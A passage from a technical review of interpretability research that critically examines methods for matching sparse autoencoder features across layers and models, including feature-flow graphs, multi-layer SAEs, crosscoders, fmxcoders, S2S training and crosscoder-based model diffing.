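Each percentage comes from only 100 pairs, so a gap of two or three points means little. In the residual stream, then, matching by direction does about as well as matching by activations. An MLP output contains only what one layer adds, so a concept is less likely to keep its direction from one MLP output to the next, and matching by activations does much better there.

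### Feature-flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues use four dictionaries around each layer because a match between two residual streams doesn't show what the layer in between contributed. The dictionaries cover the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream after it. For a feature in the last dictionary, they find the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in each of the other three. The three results are s(R) for the previous residual stream, s(A) for attention and s(M) for the MLP.

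| Previous residual stream, s(R) | Attention or MLP, s(A) or s(M) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| Low | At least one high | Created by that component |
| High | At least one high | Combined: already present and modified by the component |
| Low | Both low | Not explained by similar directions |

Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a graph of where a feature came from. Unlike SAE Match, which pairs features one to one, this rule lets several features share a predecessor. It is also simpler, and it reconstructed layer 15 from layer 14 better than the one-to-one pairing did.

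One graph starts from a particle physics feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. That feature's ancestor at layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its nearest match in the previous residual stream, a feature about dark matter experiments. At layer 17, the MLP appears to add gauge theory (s(M) = 0.79, s(R) = 0.48), and the graph's features shift from measurement towards theory. Laptev and colleagues describe both steps as combinations. Under the 0.5 cutoff they use elsewhere for s(R), both would count as new features and the graph would end at layer 17. The graph extends back to a layer 0 feature about neglect and care in families, which is hard to see as an ancestor of particle physics.

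Chaining is generally risky. When Cao and colleagues matched layer 5 of GPT-2 to layer 11 by chaining nearest directions, their judge accepted 7.8% of the pairs, compared with 20.0% for direct matching. But the judge checked whether the paired features had similar meanings, so a chain that correctly followed a gradual change in meaning would also fail.

To find out how common each origin is, Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For every active feature, they checked which of its three nearest matches were active on the same token. The largest group of features had no active match. The proportions of the other groups were unsettled in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer had an active match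 only in the MLP. The later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

These shares depend heavily on the dictionaries. Few features in Gemma traced back to attention, but attention was prominent in Llama 3.1 8B, where the dictionaries came from another team. Laptev and colleagues trained Gemma's attention dictionaries themselves and suspect that these dictionaries were not good enough. The same feature can also fall into different groups on different tokens, so the groups classify individual activations of a feature, not the feature itself.

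They then removed predecessors from the model's vectors to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest match worked better than removing a random one of the five nearest, which is evidence that the cosine ranking is informative. When a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them. For features carried over in the residual stream, some of this effect follows from arithmetic. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, subtracting one at strength 1 directly lowers the dot product with the other by 0.9.

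### Steering at several layers

Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model writes, to make a topic more or less prominent. Laptev and colleagues used flow graphs to find related features at other layers and steer them too. In one test, they suppressed features for scientific concepts while Gemma continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated how much science remained and how coherent the text was.

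Suppressing related features from layer 0 up to a chosen layer gave a better combination of the two ratings than suppressing the features of a single layer or only the ten original features. It also made the exact strength of the intervention less important. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes disturb the model less than one large one. They also tried promoting the topics of anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and found that steering several layers usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent.

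The suppression test covers one topic and one prompt, and it doesn't show that the flow graph was needed. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction of a layer 28 feature at earlier layers had about as strong an effect as adding it at layer 28. Features with similar directions may therefore steer well because they all add nearly the same vector. A good control would be to suppress the original direction at every layer, with no matching. If that worked equally well, the advantage would come from intervening repeatedly and not from finding the right ancestors.

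A flow graph can still help explain odd side effects. Strongly amplifying a feature for London at layer 12 makes Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions, and the feature's graph includes fashion features from earlier layers.

### Missed causes and forced pairs

Similar directions at successive layers show that a vector has persisted, but not that any later layer uses it. Many causal connections also don't show up as similar directions. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) examined how layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, turns features into new ones. They studied triples of features, with one each from the incoming residual stream, the MLP's output and the resulting residual stream. On tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP feature and measured the change in the feature in the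 resulting stream.

They called the effect strong if the change was at least two standard deviations. This threshold is lower than it seems. A feature with strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a drop from 1 to 0.8 counts as strong.

Of 262,735 triples, 14.5% had a strong effect. This rose to 70.2% among triples whose MLP feature and resulting feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, so a similar direction is good evidence that the MLP wrote the feature. But in 88.0% of the strong cases, neither earlier feature had a cosine that high with the resulting one. In a less complete test on Gemma 3 4B, this was true of 53.6% of strong cases. A flow graph built only from high cosines would miss all these connections.

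One reason is that features can combine. A new feature at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with "sport" and 0.8 with "city". With a cutoff of 0.9, it matches neither and appears to have no predecessor, although it is exactly 0.6 times "sport" plus 0.8 times "city".

A failed match is also weak evidence that a concept has vanished, because the mismatch may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. In a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, only 2–3% of features match one at the next layer, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. But the match rate would also be low if the dictionaries came out differently in each training run, as Papadimitriou and colleagues' largely did. A match rate between layers 5 and 6, for example, should therefore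 be compared with the rate between two dictionaries trained separately on layer 5.

One-to-one matching adds errors because it can't represent a feature that splits or two that merge. If "city" at layer 5 becomes "European city" and "other city" at layer 6, only one of the two can be matched with "city". The other must be matched with an unrelated feature, which then can't be matched with its true partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't fit this scheme. The restriction hardly matters when comparing two training runs on the same layer, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found nearly the same matched features with and without it. Matching across layers is harder because the model itself may split or merge concepts between them.

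Suvorikova and colleagues match each feature to several others in fractions instead of pairing it with one. They give each feature a weight, its average squared strength, and distribute the weights of one dictionary over the features of the other with the least total mismatch. If "European city" accounts for 64% of the weight of "city" and "other city" for 36%, an ideal plan divides the weight of "city" in those shares. On their scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in activity is the square root of each share, or 0.8 and 0.6. Correlation is a related measure, and by Balcells and colleagues' correlation standard of 0.95, "city" would probably count as having disappeared. The fractions are this clear only when the split features are considered alone, because in a full dictionary the same weight can also go to other features. Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments compare dictionaries trained on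 the same layer, but a version based on activity could also work between layers. Crosscoders and multi-layer SAEs avoid the matching step.

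## 2024 to 2026: training features jointly across layers

Dictionaries trained on several layers at once don't need their features matched across layers afterward, but they still depend on a rule for what counts as the same feature. Designs from 2024 on use different rules, and the rule partly determines what each design can find.

### Multi-layer sparse autoencoders

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues turned Yun and colleagues' shared dictionary into a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their multi-layer SAE has one encoder and one decoder for the whole residual stream. In a 12-layer model, each token provides 12 separate training examples, one per layer, and the SAE returns a list of active features for each. A feature has the same direction at every layer. Later layers have longer vectors, so to keep them from dominating training, Lawson and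 colleagues standardised all vectors and divided the reconstruction error by the variance.

Multi-layer SAEs have been trained on five Pythia models and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. With 32 active features per vector, they left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models. In the three smallest Pythia models, they did about as well as SAEs trained on one layer each.

Lawson and colleagues found that most features active on a given token were active at only one layer, but that over 10 million tokens the same features were active at many layers. The researchers had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, since the residual stream carries information forward.

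To measure this, they calculated how a feature's total strength on a token is distributed over the layers. If h(t, l) is the feature's strength on token t at layer l, the share of layer l is

P(l) = h(t, l) / Σ_k h(t, k), with the sum running over all layers k

They then took the variance of the layer number under this distribution. The variance is zero if the feature is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance is zero for each token separately, but for the two tokens together the average layer is 6 and the variance is 9.

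A feature's variance, pooled over tokens, averaged 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so most features aren't tied to a particular depth. For a single token, the variance was about 1–10% of the feature's pooled variance. The rest comes from differences between tokens, as in the example.

Lawson and colleagues attribute features that are active at only one layer to representation drift, the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next. When a concept's direction changes, a different feature has to represent it, as with Yun and colleagues' factors. TopK may add to the effect by cutting off features whose scores have hardly changed. A feature that is active at only one layer is therefore weak evidence that its concept lasts for only one layer.

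They also checked whether the dictionary contained near-copies of the same feature for different layers, and found few pairs of features with very similar directions. This rules out many near-copies, but the dictionary could still contain separate features for a concept whose direction changed between layers.

In another test, they translated each layer's vectors with a tuned lens, a linear map trained to bring them closer to the final layer's coordinates. Features became somewhat more spread out over the layers for single tokens, but the pooled spread fell to 37–41%. The contrast between one token and many remained.

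How spread out a feature appears across layers also depends on the measure. A feature active equally at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one active equally at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of only 0.67, although it is active at more layers. With larger dictionaries, features became more spread out by variance but were active at fewer layers.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shares one SAE between layers but gives it only one layer's vector per token. A small router sums the token's vectors from the middle layers, uses the sum to score each layer and picks the layer with the highest score. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 active features, this produced 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs, and GPT-4o rated a sample of them 22.3% higher. But a router that picked layers at random sometimes produced even more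 features, so part of the gain seems to come from covering more layers. The method also can't show whether a feature persists across layers, because the SAE never receives two layers' vectors for the same token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet optimised it for finding features that span layers.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature's direction change. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the design in October 2024, when Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described it in what they called a preliminary research note. For one token with activation a_l at each layer l, the crosscoder computes

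f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l a_l + b_enc)

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

loss = Σ_l ‖a_l − â_l‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

Each layer has its own encoder weights. The first line adds up each feature's scores across layers, so the feature gets a single strength for all layers. The second line uses a separate decoder for each layer to rebuild that layer's vector from these strengths. In the loss, d_i,l is the direction of feature i at layer l, and its length is the decoder norm. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its decoder norms across layers.

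Suppose "sport" has the direction (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 2) at layer 10, because the model has rotated the concept by 90 degrees and doubled its scale. If the concept has a strength of 0.8 in a text, its contribution is (0.8, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1.6) at layer 10. The penalty is 0.8 × (1 + 2) = 2.4. A multi-layer SAE would need two features for this, but a crosscoder needs only one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Yun and colleagues identified a feature across layers by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the data on which it is active.

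The single strength doesn't show at which layer the feature was active on a particular text. Lawson and colleagues had begun with a similar design and dropped it partly for this reason. They also doubted that one list of features should describe both an early layer, which mostly encodes the token itself, and a late layer, which contains information brought in from the surrounding text through attention.

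Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. At large compute budgets, however, the separate SAEs used computation about twice as efficiently. The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it described the whole model with fewer active features. A concept present at all 18 layers can count as one active feature in a crosscoder but as 18 in separate SAEs.

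To see how features persist across layers, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features by layer, with each feature's largest norm set to 1. Most features peaked at one layer and had smaller norms before and after it. Some norms dropped suddenly, but more often they declined gradually, and many features had substantial norms at most or all layers. The norms can be read as showing where a feature appears, where it is strongest and where it fades.

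The penalty adds up a feature's norms across layers, so a unit of norm increases it by the same amount at every layer. An alternative is to join the feature's directions into one long vector and penalise its length. If a feature has a norm of 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at another would then raise the penalty from 1 to only about 1.005, compared with 1.1 for the sum. The sum is therefore better at producing features that belong to particular layers.

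A gradual rise can also have several explanations. Successive layers may compute a feature together, or one layer may produce it and the next ones amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would take more research, ideally by tracing the model's computation.

The results on directions are probably the most useful for matching features across layers. Most features' directions were far more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed high. One example feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly, so the residual stream doesn't simply carry such features along unchanged.

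The drift may come from the MLPs, judging by a smaller crosscoder trained on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features in both, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly related on average. The MLP thus seems to pass on many features in new directions, which would explain why matching by direction does so badly on MLP outputs. Features found only in the output were often more abstract than the features they were computed from. For example, one responds to words such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of the input features that contribute most to it responds to one particular word of this kind.

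### Decoder norms and what a feature depends on

In 2026, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether decoder norms really show how many layers a feature depends on. For each feature, they measured its dependence s_l on each layer and calculated

coherence = Σ_l s_l / (largest s_l)

With eight layers, the score runs from 1, if the feature depends on only one layer, to 8, if it depends equally on all of them. A feature whose dependences on the eight layers are 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 scores 2, even though it depends on five of them.

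They used two measures of dependence. For norm coherence, s_l is the decoder norm at layer l. For functional coherence, they set the crosscoder's input from layer l to zero and measured how much the feature's strength z changed:

s_l = average of |z − z without layer l| / z

In Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders scored above 7 out of 8 by decoder norm but only about 2 by the functional measure. A feature can therefore have large decoder norms at nearly every layer even when the crosscoder detects it from only one or two.

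Demou and colleagues see this as a failure to learn features that span layers. It does show that decoder norms are a poor guide to what a feature's strength depends on. But norm coherence measures the decoder, while functional coherence measures the encoder. Suppose the residual stream carries "sport" unchanged through all eight layers. The encoder can get the correct strength from any one layer and ignore the other seven, while the decoder needs a direction for all eight. The norm coherence would be 8 and the functional coherence 1, even though the concept is present at every layer, so functional coherence doesn't reliably measure a concept's life span either.

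The decoder norm can also mislead when used alone, because it reflects correlation. A high norm at layer 10 shows that the vectors there differ when the feature is active, but not that the layer still encodes the concept found at layer 4. The concept may have changed between those layers, as with Yun and colleagues' factor for parentheses and unit conversions.

### Factorisation and masking

Demou and colleagues trace the low functional scores to two causes. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for every layer and a loss that adds up the layers' errors, so nothing pushes a feature to mean the same thing in every layer. The loss also doesn't penalise a feature for depending on a single layer. Their fmxcoders ("factorized masked crosscoders") address both causes.

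To link the layers, they build each weight from three small matrices:

weight for coordinate j, feature i and layer l = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All features share the matrices A_j for the coordinates and C_l for the layers, and only B_i belongs to feature i. The encoder and the decoder each have their own set.

Demou and colleagues describe this as a low-rank bottleneck, but it barely restricts the features at the size they used for their main results. In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, each feature has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 encoder weights. In the factorised version, each feature has almost as many free parameters, because B_i has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries. Smaller matrices do restrict the features, but they made reconstruction and classification worse. The benefit may therefore come more from shared weights being easier to train than from the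 restriction.

The other change, layer masking, addresses the second cause. During training, it sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer this way. A feature that depends on a single layer disappears whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that the encoder can detect from several layers.

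All versions had 16,384 features and were trained on eight middle layers of four models. The table shows how well a single feature identified a class, such as a news topic or a programming language. Scores are F1 in percent, averaged over six classification datasets.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer SAE | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
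| Factorised, no masking | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Factorised, 5% masking | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

The factorised crosscoders beat the other two methods on every model. Their reconstruction error was roughly 30–50% lower than the standard crosscoder's, although the SAE still reconstructed Gemma's activations better. But the baselines are weak. If half the texts in each test belong to the class, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67%, which is better than nearly all the scores in the first two rows. Each result comes from a single training run.

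GPT-4o mini classified each feature by whether the tokens that activated it most strongly shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. By this measure, the standard crosscoders had between 128 and 405 meaningful features, and the factorised ones with masking had between 1,195 and 3,319. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherences were much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8. The digit feature's low functional coherence isn't surprising, since one layer is probably enough to tell that a token is a digit.

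### How much of the spread comes from masking

In Pythia-410M, average functional coherence rose steadily from about 2 without masking to about 4 when each layer had a 10% chance of removal. This result is partly circular, because training rewards features that survive the removal of layers, and coherence is measured by removing layers and checking whether features survive. Changing the size of the factorisation had almost no effect on coherence.

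Masking increases coherence only in a crosscoder whose layers are linked. When Demou and colleagues applied it to a standard crosscoder, which has separate weights for each layer, coherence stayed at about 2. Their explanation is that a feature can easily extend to new layers only if the layers share weights.

Even then, a high score describes how the crosscoder detects a feature, not how the language model uses it. In the example of "sport" carried through eight layers, masking would raise the functional coherence from 1 towards 8 without any change to the language model. The higher score would help someone tracing concepts because it better matches where the concept is, but it wouldn't show whether the layers compute the concept together or merely pass it on.

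Masking also lowers individual features' F1 scores as classifiers by 5 to 9 points. The counts of meaningful features compare only the masked version with the standard crosscoder, so they don't show whether masking or factorisation was responsible for the difference. A better test would use a measure that the training doesn't reward. For example, one could train a separate probe for US states at each layer and check whether the feature's dependence on a layer follows the probe's accuracy there.

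### Training each layer's features to predict the next layer's

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, return to a separate dictionary for each layer but train neighbouring dictionaries to fit together. In their method, S2S, the encoder at layer t turns the vector h_t into a list of features z_t with TopK. The decoder then predicts the next layer's vector instead of rebuilding the current one:

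ĥ_t+1 = W_dec,t z_t + b_dec,t

The training has two phases:

1. With 64 active features, each layer's dictionary learns to predict the next layer's vector. The last one learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
2. With 32 active features, training starts again at the last layer and moves backwards. Each earlier dictionary now learns to predict the next layer's features.

In the second phase, the predicted vector ĥ_t+1 passes through the next layer's encoder, which is already fixed. The loss is the squared difference between the resulting feature strengths and those computed from the true vector. Training in the opposite direction, from the first layer to the last, gave weaker steering results on all eight models.

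To follow a feature from one layer to the next, Kaneko and colleagues use a correspondence matrix:

M = W_enc,t+1 W_dec,t

The entry for features i and j is the dot product of feature i's direction at layer t with feature j's encoder weights at layer t+1. It shows how much feature i would raise feature j's score. In the earlier SAE Match example, "sport" lies at (1, 0), and the three features at the next layer lie at (0.6, 0.8), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). If their encoders use the same directions, the entries for "sport" are 0.6, 0.96 and 0. Feature 2 is the most likely successor, but feature 1 also has a substantial entry. The matrix can represent splitting and merging, which a one-to-one match can't. The entries don't account for TopK, so a high entry doesn't guarantee that the later feature will be active.

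Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other methods on eight language models, with five training runs each. The table shows averages over the eight models for four of the methods. The end-to-end SAE learns features that preserve the model's output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

| | SAE | End-to-end SAE | Crosscoder | S2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a feature's matrix entries held by the five largest | 22% | 32% | 37% | 54% |
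| Change in output after replacing a layer's vector (KL, lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Further change after removing the strongest features (KL) | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.216 |
| Shift in sentiment from steering | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.188 |

The first row is the least informative. Kaneko and colleagues caution that the correspondence scores overlap with the training objective, and use the scores only to check that the training had its intended effect. The comparison doesn't suit crosscoders either, because a crosscoder feature's successor at the next layer is the feature itself, so the matrix isn't needed to find it.

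One of Kaneko and colleagues' controls shows that a high score is easy to get. They replaced the decoder and the next encoder with a single learned map from one layer's features to the next layer's. This raised the share of the five largest entries to 77%, but the features preserved the model's output much less well (a KL divergence of 0.185 instead of 0.048). The direct map also failed to align the two layers. One layer's feature scores before TopK explained 59% of the variance in the next layer's scores with S2S but only 31% with the direct map, about the same as when the researchers assumed that the layer left the vector unchanged.

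The shares are surprisingly high for all the methods. The dictionaries for GPT-2 Large have 20,480 features in 1,280 dimensions. If all the encoder weight vectors had length 1 and random directions, the thousands of small overlaps would add up to more than 450, so even five perfect matches would make up only about 1% of the total. The reported share for this model is 23% for the plain SAE and 55% for S2S. One possible explanation is that a few features have much larger encoder weights than the rest. They would be among the top five for many features without being their successors. Counting how often each feature appears in a top five would show whether this happens.

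The results on the model's output are better evidence. For the third row of the table, Kaneko and colleagues set the one to eight strongest features at a layer to zero and measured how much further the output moved from the original. The effect was largest for S2S on every model except Pythia-160M. Removing the strongest features could have a large effect simply because it removes a lot of the vector, so on GPT-2 Large they also removed other active features of similar magnitude. Removing the strongest features had 1.52 times as much effect as removing the others in S2S, and 1.37 times as much in the end-to-end SAE.

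For steering, they found the features that differed between positive and negative sentences, or between true and false answers, and changed them at every layer while the model ran. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the strength of each intervention until every method changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. S2S then did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. Its advantage in sentiment is modest, as the table shows, but its gain in truthfulness is suspiciously large. Steering raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on 163 multiple-choice questions by 49.8 percentage points, and a gain that large in such a small model needs replication.

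None of these tests shows directly that a chain of matrix entries follows one concept. Kaneko and colleagues made a small check of single steps in GPT-2 Large. One language model described 50 features at layer 17 and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair of descriptions referred to the same concept. It judged that 72% of S2S pairs did, compared with 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. The researchers also followed a feature for phrases such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to layer 17. At each step, its strongest successor held 27% to 31% of the total. A feature for local syntax faded, with its strongest successor's share falling from 17% to 7%.

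The training may make such fading harder to find. It favours features at layer t that help predict the features at layer t+1, and Kaneko and colleagues note that it may suppress features that contribute less. A concept that the model drops after layer t would help little with that prediction, so it could be missing from layer t's dictionary even though the layer encodes it.

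## 2024 to 2026: finding what two models share and where they differ

Crosscoders can learn one set of features for two models, just as they can for several layers. The simpler approach is to train a dictionary for each model and then match the features. Separate models have different axes, so researchers match features by the text that activates them, as Peng and colleagues did for Gemini and Nemotron.

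### Matching features between language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know whether two models arrange their shared features in the same way. If the features for "rage" and "fear" lie close together in one model, for example, they might also lie close together in another. The procedure has four steps:

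1. Run the same text through both models and their sparse autoencoders.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose strengths correlate most with its own.
3. Keep only one-to-one pairs that have a top token in common, and drop those that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding.
4. Compare the decoder directions of the paired features using scores that ignore rotation.

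The second step compares strengths token by token, so both models have to split text into the same tokens.

Lan and colleagues used two scores. SVCCA reduces each model's directions to their main components, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the pairs, and averages these correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model, then measures how closely the rankings of these distances agree between the two models. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the pairings and recomputed both scores.

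The paper highlights a comparison of layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA was 0.70 for matched feature pairs and 0.009 for shuffled ones. RSA was 0.195 for matched pairs and 0.0004 for shuffled ones, so the distances between features agree only loosely. Scores were highest between middle layers, both for these two models and in comparisons of Gemma 1 with Gemma 2 and of two Pythia models. Early layers scored much lower, and layer 0 did no better than chance.

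These scores cover only the well-matched pairs that passed the filters, about 10–30% of the total. The Gemma comparisons also used just 22,500 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in that sample, too few times for a meaningful correlation.

Random shuffling is a lenient control because even a rough match by topic would beat it. A stricter test shuffled pairs only within a topic. For 24 emotion features in the two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the correct pairs and 0.15 after shuffling. Most topics passed this test, but the 21 country features in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 did not (0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could be chance). Where a match exists, the features therefore seem to have similar neighbours in both models.

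### Features that persist through fine-tuning

Correlation can also show what happens to features when a model is fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) started with a one-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on children's stories. They merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights.

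Each of the four models had its own dictionary of 16,384 features. A feature counted as persisting if its strengths correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the next model. An unmatched feature counted as having disappeared if it was in the earlier model, and as having emerged if it was in the later one.

Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features back to one of the fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. The features that survived from the base model to the merged one were mostly related to code.

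A feature for variable assignment, as in "x = 5", persisted through all four models with an average correlation of 0.85. A feature for Python's "except" clauses no longer had a close match in the Lua model. The best match there had a correlation of only 0.41, but it also responds to "except", along with many other tokens, so the Lua model may still encode the concept as part of a broader feature.

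The 6%, like the match rate between Gemini and Nemotron, needs to be compared with a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same model. Horn and Elliott say that features correlate better between two similar transformers trained on identical data, so fine-tuning probably explains part of the loss.

### Mamba and Pythia: a confounded comparison

Dictionary size can also distort such comparisons. Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the transformer Pythia-70M with Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention and compresses its input so far into a fixed-size state. The researchers wanted to know whether this bottleneck leads to different concepts.

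They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which measures how much the sets of tokens that activate the two features overlap. Balcells and colleagues used the same measure to compare features across layers. They called a pair aligned if the similarity was above 0.35. By this standard, 99.98% of Mamba's features had a counterpart in Pythia.

However, no pair scored above 0.41. If two features are active on the same number of tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means that they share only about half of those tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the cutoff after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. Such a baseline matters because frequent features overlap by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on a random half of all tokens would have a similarity of 0.33. Every Mamba feature's best match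 scored between 0.23 and 0.41, a narrow range that very frequent features could produce without any shared concepts.

The two dictionaries also had different sizes, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. This could affect the results in two ways:

- Each Mamba feature has more candidates to match with, which raises the similarity of the best one.
- A smaller dictionary has to combine more concepts in each feature, which could make Mamba's features look less specific than Pythia's.

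The second problem affects the study's main example of a difference. One Pythia feature responds only to line breaks after times in tables. Its Mamba counterpart also responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to group these together, but they concede that the small dictionary could have the same effect. The obvious next step would be to train dictionaries of equal size.

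### Comparing two models without matching

A fine-tuned model usually keeps roughly the same axes as its base model, so researchers can reuse the base model's dictionary to compare the two. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analyzed the resulting models with the base model's dictionary. Each feature then refers to the same direction before and after fine-tuning, but a concept missing from that dictionary can't appear as a feature of its own. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a more flexible method for language models adapted to handle images. The method continues training the base model's dictionary on the adapted model, then compares each feature's direction before and after this extra training.

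Another option is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on each token and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the two models encode identically cancels out, so the dictionary only has to represent the changes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder.

Subtraction doesn't work for unrelated models, which have different axes and often different numbers of coordinates. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each model its own encoder and decoder, as it does for each layer. A feature then has a single strength but two directions, one per model.

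The lengths of the two directions, their decoder norms, should show which model uses the feature. For feature i, the relative decoder norm is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,A‖ / (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

where dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B are its directions in models A and B. With norms of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which researchers would usually read as exclusive to model A. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 0 one that is exclusive to B.

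Lindsey and colleagues applied this idea when they introduced crosscoders. They compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found three separate groups of features: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning seemed to have created the last group.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these exclusive features are artifacts of the L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's strength and decoder norms.

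The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in one model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's. The feature has strength 1, and the penalty is 0.6 times the sum of its two decoder norms. For the base model, a norm of 0.3 gives a perfect reconstruction but a penalty of 0.18, while a norm of 0 gives a squared error of only 0.09 and no penalty. The crosscoder therefore sets the base norm to 0. The chat norm shrinks only to 0.7, so the relative decoder norm for the chat model is 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model encodes it too.

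The second problem, latent decoupling, arises when both models encode a concept in the same way but on partly different texts. For example, both might encode "medical risk" on questions about drug doses, while only the chat model encodes it on questions about sports injuries and only the base model on news reports. The best description has a shared feature for drug doses and an exclusive feature for each of the other cases. But the crosscoder could also learn two features, one for all the texts where the chat model encodes the concept and one for all the texts where the base model does. Both would be active on drug doses, and if all the directions have length 1, their penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2, the same as for one shared feature with two directions. L1 training therefore doesn't favor the better description, and the two-feature version makes the shared concept look like a separate, exclusive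 feature in each model.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and ask how much of its chat direction the base model's activations contain. For the base model's activations h, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β · f · d_chat − h_base‖²

where f is the feature's strength on each token. They calculate a second β for the chat model's activations and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3.

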